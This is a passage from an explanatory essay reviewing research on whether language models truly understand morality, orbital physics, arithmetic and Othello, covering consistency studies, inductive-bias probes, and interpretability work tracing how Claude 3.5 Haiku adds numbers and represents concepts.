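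Rewording can change a model's verdict even when the facts are the same. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave substantially different, sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* adds that a model can judge the same dilemma differently when asked about it twice.

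*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 American participants on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured doing nothing over taking action more strongly than people did. In a follow-up with 474 participants, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people did not. A model with this tendency may answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", even though nobody can follow both answers.

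This is a serious fault in an adviser, since most people ask only once. But the model may have some grasp of the dilemma, because it could tend to answer "no" and still be more reluctant to recommend the worse option.

Other research found models to be more consistent. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to several models, including GPT-4o. They reworded the questions, translated them into other languages, and compared multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones. The models were fairly consistent across all these changes, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. The 165 people in the study were also less consistent on some topics than on others.

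The difficulty of the cases probably explains part of the disagreement between these studies. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reworded dilemmas without changing their meaning, and also found the models proficient on cases that weren't dilemmas. Slight rewording is more likely to change a judgment when the considerations are nearly balanced, in people as well as in models.

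People can also be swayed by details unrelated to the quality of advice. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, two groups compared the same pieces of advice from GPT-4 and Appiah. The group that wasn't told the sources preferred GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the group that saw them labeled. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a person had written, regardless of the actual source. In the same study, the framing of a scenario influenced the judgments of both people and GPT-3.5, and may have influenced GPT-3.5 more.

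Most people are inconsistent too, so inconsistency alone can't show that a model lacks moral competence unless most people also lack it. The kind of inconsistency is more informative. Someone who trusts a familiar source too much may still be weighing the right considerations, while an adviser who says "no" when asked about each of two opposite courses of action is answering based on how the question is phrased.

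*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests only for consistency. Its method generates cases that vary by social setting and by moral foundation, a set of categories that social scientists also use to label texts. It then checks whether a model identifies the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter. The method avoids using another language model to judge the answers. That would be circular, because someone would first have to show that the judge was morally sensitive. But a model can be consistently wrong, so testers also need changes that should alter the answer.

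### When reliable advice is enough

For many purposes, it may not matter how a model arrives at its advice, because a good argument is just as good when it comes from a system that doesn't understand it. Someone who asks whether to tell a friend about an affair receives reasons along with the recommendation and can judge those reasons herself, just as readers of The Ethicist can judge Appiah's reasons without being able to inspect his thinking.

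Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further and argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. It suggests that sceptics put their own dilemmas to one of the best models. This is sensible because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now well behind those models, so results from the older two may be out of date. But a reader impressed by the reply is judging it as Dillion and colleagues' raters did, and her impression is open to the same doubts about style and familiarity.

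The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, doesn't think that current systems have moral competence. He and his co-authors give the example of a system that decides who receives an organ transplant. Nobody may read the reasons for each decision, and the same fault could affect thousands of patients. They argue that showing competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on that scale.

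Suppose that the sickest patients at a hospital usually have the longest medical files, because doctors have run more tests on them. A model that ranked patients by file length would agree with the hospital's ethicists most of the time. But if an unconscious patient arrived from abroad with a one-page file, the model would rank her last, although her need was the greatest. If all the earlier patients had been ordinary cases, no one could have predicted this error from the model's record of good decisions.

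A defender of reliability can answer that the hospital should have tested the model on more unusual patients. That would help, and Haas and colleagues recommend much the same. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. It is about how far to trust a good record outside the range of cases that produced it, which depends on what the model was relying on.

### Experts who disagree

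Comparing a model with "the ethicist" assumes there is one expert answer to match. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* uses MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program, to illustrate the problem. A professional ethicist trained it on situations such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated four duties, including respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, by how strongly they applied, and then said which response was right. The program looked for a rule that would explain all her decisions.

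MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it could predict what its trainer would say. Medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical theories, so another trainer might have produced a different program.

The same difficulty affects most tests of language models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 evaluations and found that most tested whether models matched human judgments. They argue against treating any single answer as correct, because reasonable people can disagree about moral questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched people's judgments well on real dilemmas where most people agreed. Where people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. People are also most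 likely to want advice in those cases.

Scoring the reasons instead of the verdict helps somewhat when ethicists disagree. Two ethicists who disagree about whether a woman should report her brother to the police may still agree that a good adviser would mention both his safety and the harm to his victim. Kilov and colleagues can give credit for mentioning these considerations without deciding which ethicist is right. However, their scores also depend on how much weight each consideration deserves, and ethicists often disagree about that.

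Experts agree much more widely about what is irrelevant to a verdict than about the verdict itself. A utilitarian and a Catholic theologian may reach opposite verdicts on the father's donation, but neither would change their verdict because the clinic moved the appointment to Tuesday. Testers can therefore identify some bad reasons for a verdict without settling which verdict is correct.

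## Orbits and sums: looking for the rule behind correct predictions

Changing one detail of a dilemma tests a model only through its answers. Researchers can also test a model in ways they can't test a child. They can train copies of it on a related task and see how the copies generalise, or change the numbers inside it while it works and see whether its answer changes as expected.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, retrained a model that predicts the paths of planets. They chose this subject because astronomers predicted orbits accurately before anyone could explain them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation:

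F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

In Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. We can predict a planet's position next month from Kepler's ellipses, but we need Newton's law to calculate how strongly the sun pulls on it.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

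### The inductive bias probe

A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the examples allow several. The *inductive bias probe* tests for this bias by training copies of a model on many small new tasks.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes the simplest case, a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" each time. Suppose that it starts on pad 1:

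| Calls | Frog ends on |
|---|---|
| Right, right, left | Pad 2 |
| Right, stay | Pad 2 |
| Right, right, right, left | Pad 3 |

A model first learns to predict the next call from the calls so far. The researchers then give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, train a copy of the model on 100 labelled lists of calls, and have it label new lists. They repeat this 100 times with new random labels. A model that labels lists by the frog's position will always give the first two lists the same label, and will give the third a different label about half the time. If it uses the last call instead, it will always give the first and third lists the same label.

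With five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating lists that end on the same pad alike and 0.68 for distinguishing lists that end on different pads, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both predicted a possible next call 100% of the time, but a model that predicted "stay" every time would do the same, because the frog can always stay where it is.

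For the planets, the labels were calculated from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine how the planets move next under Newton's laws. The retrained copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits whose states were nearly the same.

### Forces that don't follow Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the force itself. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. They ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies:

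| | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁ × m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The search found Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers applied it to predictions from a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so it was capable of finding the right answer.

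Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it makes up a different law for each galaxy. The formulas are weak evidence for this, because the galaxies were random samples from the same test data. The search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, so it had to describe bad predictions with some combination of these. The odd formulas probably mean that no simple formula fitted the predictions, and the model was probably not following any of the formulas the search found.

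Another problem is that the simulated planets were very light compared with their suns, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path. The model could hardly have learned the masses from the paths, while the program used for comparison was given them. But the researchers partly allowed for this by giving the model two known forces from each test system. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the paths do depend on both. The formula for that version was m₁ / e^r. This force falls with distance, but at the wrong rate, and it doesn't depend on the second mass. So missing information doesn't seem to fully explain the model's failure.

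General language models were not much better. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet at 450 moments, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the other 440. They repeated this for five solar systems, and most results were poor.

These models can certainly state Newton's law, and applying it here takes little work. Within one solar system the masses stay the same, so the force multiplied by r² is constant. In the example that the researchers print, the sun is at the origin, and the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The last position is (−20.28, −15.66), so the force there follows in three steps:

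1. r² at the known point: 26.06² + 7.01² = 728.3
2. r² at the last point: 20.28² + 15.66² = 656.5
3. Force at the last point: 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 / 656.5 = 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and did not mention force. A model could have learned the law but not recognised that it applied, or could have used a shortcut instead of calculating 450 values. Running the same test with the word "force" in the prompt would help separate these explanations from a failure to understand the law.

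*NewtonBench* (2025) tests language models on 324 problems about physical laws that its designers altered so that a model can't succeed by reciting the textbook version. The models can run simulated experiments to find the altered law. *NewtonBench* describes the ability of eleven leading models to find these laws as "clear but fragile".

### Whether a good predictor needs the law

Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it was so small, so every path in the training data was an ellipse. For an ellipse, Kepler's geometry and Newton's law predict the same next position. No example in the data could distinguish the two, so a model could predict every orbit correctly without the idea of force.

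This makes the result less surprising, but the test is still fair. Vafa and colleagues wanted to check the popular idea that a model will discover the underlying laws if it learns to predict well enough, and their model is a good counterexample. The result is much weaker evidence that the model learned nothing general about orbits.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) partly blame the missing law on how the original model received positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues instead used the coordinates themselves and added small random errors during training, which kept the model's own mistakes from building up.

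They then varied how many past positions the model could use. Newton's laws require only two, provided that the interval between them is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time interval)²

Suppose an object moving along a line is at 10 and then at 12. With no force acting on it, it will next reach 14. If it reaches only 13.5, a force has held it back by 0.5. So a model given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force to predict the next one well. A model given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

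To see which quantities the models represented, Liu and colleagues tried to read them from the models' internal numbers:

| Past positions available | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models with a longer memory also predicted more accurately, so good prediction was, if anything, a sign of Kepler's approach. The task was easier than Vafa and colleagues' in one important way, since every sun had the same mass and a planet's position alone determined its acceleration. Even so, the results make it hard to conclude from the missing law that a model has learned only a collection of tricks. It may have something close to Kepler's concept of an orbit without having a concept of force.

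Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian model could work in situations quite unlike its training data. They could test this by sending a second star past the planet, because the planet's path would then no longer be an ellipse.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Retraining shows how a model approaches a new task, but not how it performs the one it has already learned. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied the latter by tracing what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

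Individual units in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. So the researchers trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's activity using 30 million *features*. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers can propose an explanation of a particular answer by tracing which features influence which others, and then test it by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

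For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run at the same time:

- The rough path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The exact path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together, the paths give 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so only one of them is within five of 92. The same reasoning works for any sum if the rough estimate is less than five away from the right answer.

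If the paths are separate, interfering with one should leave the other mostly intact. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the exact path. Suppressing the features for the final 9 fit the pattern less well, giving 91 where 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

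The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But when they traced the answer in that same conversation, they found the two parallel paths again. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process that leaves it unable to report how it adds.

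This is strong evidence that a model's account of its method can be wrong, which is also the main doubt about the rules that models state for grid puzzles. Claude gave its one-word answer before explaining it, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. The evidence is weaker for models that write out their steps first, because they may use a written step such as "carry the 1" to reach the answer.

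People are often in a similar position. As Anthropic points out, even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. An adult who remembers that 6 × 7 is 42 might explain the answer by adding six sevens, but few people would conclude that she doesn't understand multiplication.

### An unusual method or a missing concept

Claude's two paths rely on facts about addition, not surface cues. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a good estimate of the sum's size determines the other digits. Even if having a concept requires the right kind of process, it is hard to exclude this one just because it is unusual, since many adults add 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1.

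The model also uses this method in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

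It is less clear how far the method extends to larger numbers. An estimate of the sum and its last digit are enough for 36 + 59, but for a six-digit sum the estimate would have to be extremely precise to determine the middle digits. Other models seem to handle longer numbers by working on each digit separately. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found this in a very small network trained only to add. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits in general language models, and could change one digit of an answer by interfering with one group.

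Sums with many carries are good dissociating items for a method like this. A model that added 49,998 + 3 digit by digit without carrying would answer 49,991 instead of 50,001. If a model gets such sums right at lengths it has rarely seen in training, it is hard to deny that the model can add in general.

Addition is only part of what a child learns about numbers. A child who understands counting also knows that "five" is how many lemons are left in the bowl when she takes one from six. The paths for 36 + 59 connect numerals to other numerals, and tracing those paths cannot show whether the model connects any numeral to a quantity of things.

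### Reading the board inside an Othello model

The best-known evidence that a model can learn more than its task directly requires comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random games. It received only lists of moves, such as "A4", without the rules or any picture of the board.

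The trained model predicted an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised the games. When Li and colleagues removed from the training data all the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the total, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a *decoder*, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal numbers. At best, it got 1.7% of the squares wrong. A decoder trained on a model that had not learned Othello got a quarter of them wrong, so the decoder was not working out the whole board by itself.

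A simpler decoder, which can only add up weighted numbers, was wrong about at least 20% of the squares, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found one when they described each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by colour, as Li and colleagues had. When a decoder fails, or a child fails a test, the reason may only be that the researcher tested for the wrong thing.

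A different weakness of decoding is that it can succeed even if the model contains information about the board only as a by-product and chooses its moves by some other method. Similarly, the handwriting in a letter might show that its writer is left-handed, even if she didn't use that fact when deciding what to write.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal numbers until the decoder reported that one disc had changed colour, and then let the model continue. An invented row of three squares shows what should happen if the model uses the board and it is Black's turn:

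| Left | Middle | Right | Can Black play on the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | Empty | Yes, because this traps the white disc |
| Black | Black (after the change) | Empty | No, because there is nothing to trap |

The moves stay the same, so a model that worked directly from the list of moves should make the same prediction. Li and colleagues found that the predictions changed to match the altered board. This is much better evidence than decoding alone that the model uses the board to choose its moves.

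### Why the same model can fail on new tasks

Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to Othello, and their results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues. They gave each board a random label and checked whether a retrained model gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same board. Their transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer that had never learned Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game did not seem to improve either score.

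However, learning random labels requires a model to treat two boards as unrelated even if they differ by only one disc, whereas a sensible learner would tend to give similar boards similar labels. A model could represent every disc correctly and still get a low score because of this tendency.

The same researchers got very different results on more natural tasks. The model that had learned Othello correctly judged whether there were more black or white discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the model that hadn't. It was also better at judging which half of the board had more black discs (96.5% against 85.5%). It had evidently learned something useful about the board from learning to predict moves.

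Vafa and colleagues suggest that the model mainly tracks which moves are legal. When they trained a model to reconstruct the whole board, it often made mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The legal moves may be the information the model can reuse most easily, but it must also keep other information about the board. Two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones a few turns later, so a model that didn't keep track of the difference would soon make illegal moves.

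Other researchers, whom Vafa and colleagues cite, describe the inner workings of Othello models as a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that together usually give the right result. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' experiment, because the partial rules could produce a fairly accurate board, which the model then uses to choose a move.

### The limits of looking inside

Studies of newer models often stop at decoding. In 2026, Mondorf and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of grid puzzles, and Liu and colleagues decoded the force and the ellipse from their orbit models. Neither group altered what it found to see whether the predictions would change.

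Interventions can also show that a model reaches the same answer in more than one way. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin", and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a more direct route that skipped the state, so the model used both reasoning and a shortcut.

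These methods work best when researchers already know what they are looking for. Vafa and colleagues had to specify Newton's laws before they could test for them, and a decoder for force would not reveal a useful quantity that no physicist has named. Lindsey and colleagues avoid part of this problem by finding features first and interpreting them afterwards, but they report satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published examples are the successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also two years old, and later models may not add or recall capitals in the same way.

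The names of features raise the problem of the pseudoconcept again. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude's prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen. Features that the researchers associate with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the word did not appear. Suppressing them changed the model's next question from one about her eyesight to one about her appetite, which would suit a different diagnosis.

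So the features clearly affected the answer. But the researchers named them by looking at texts in which they were active, and the strongest influences on them were pregnancy and then blood pressure. A feature that responded to any pregnant woman with high blood pressure would be active in most texts about pre-eclampsia and would have passed the same test. To distinguish such a feature from one specific to pre-eclampsia, the researchers could describe a pregnant woman whose blood pressure had been high for years and who had no other sign of pre-eclampsia.
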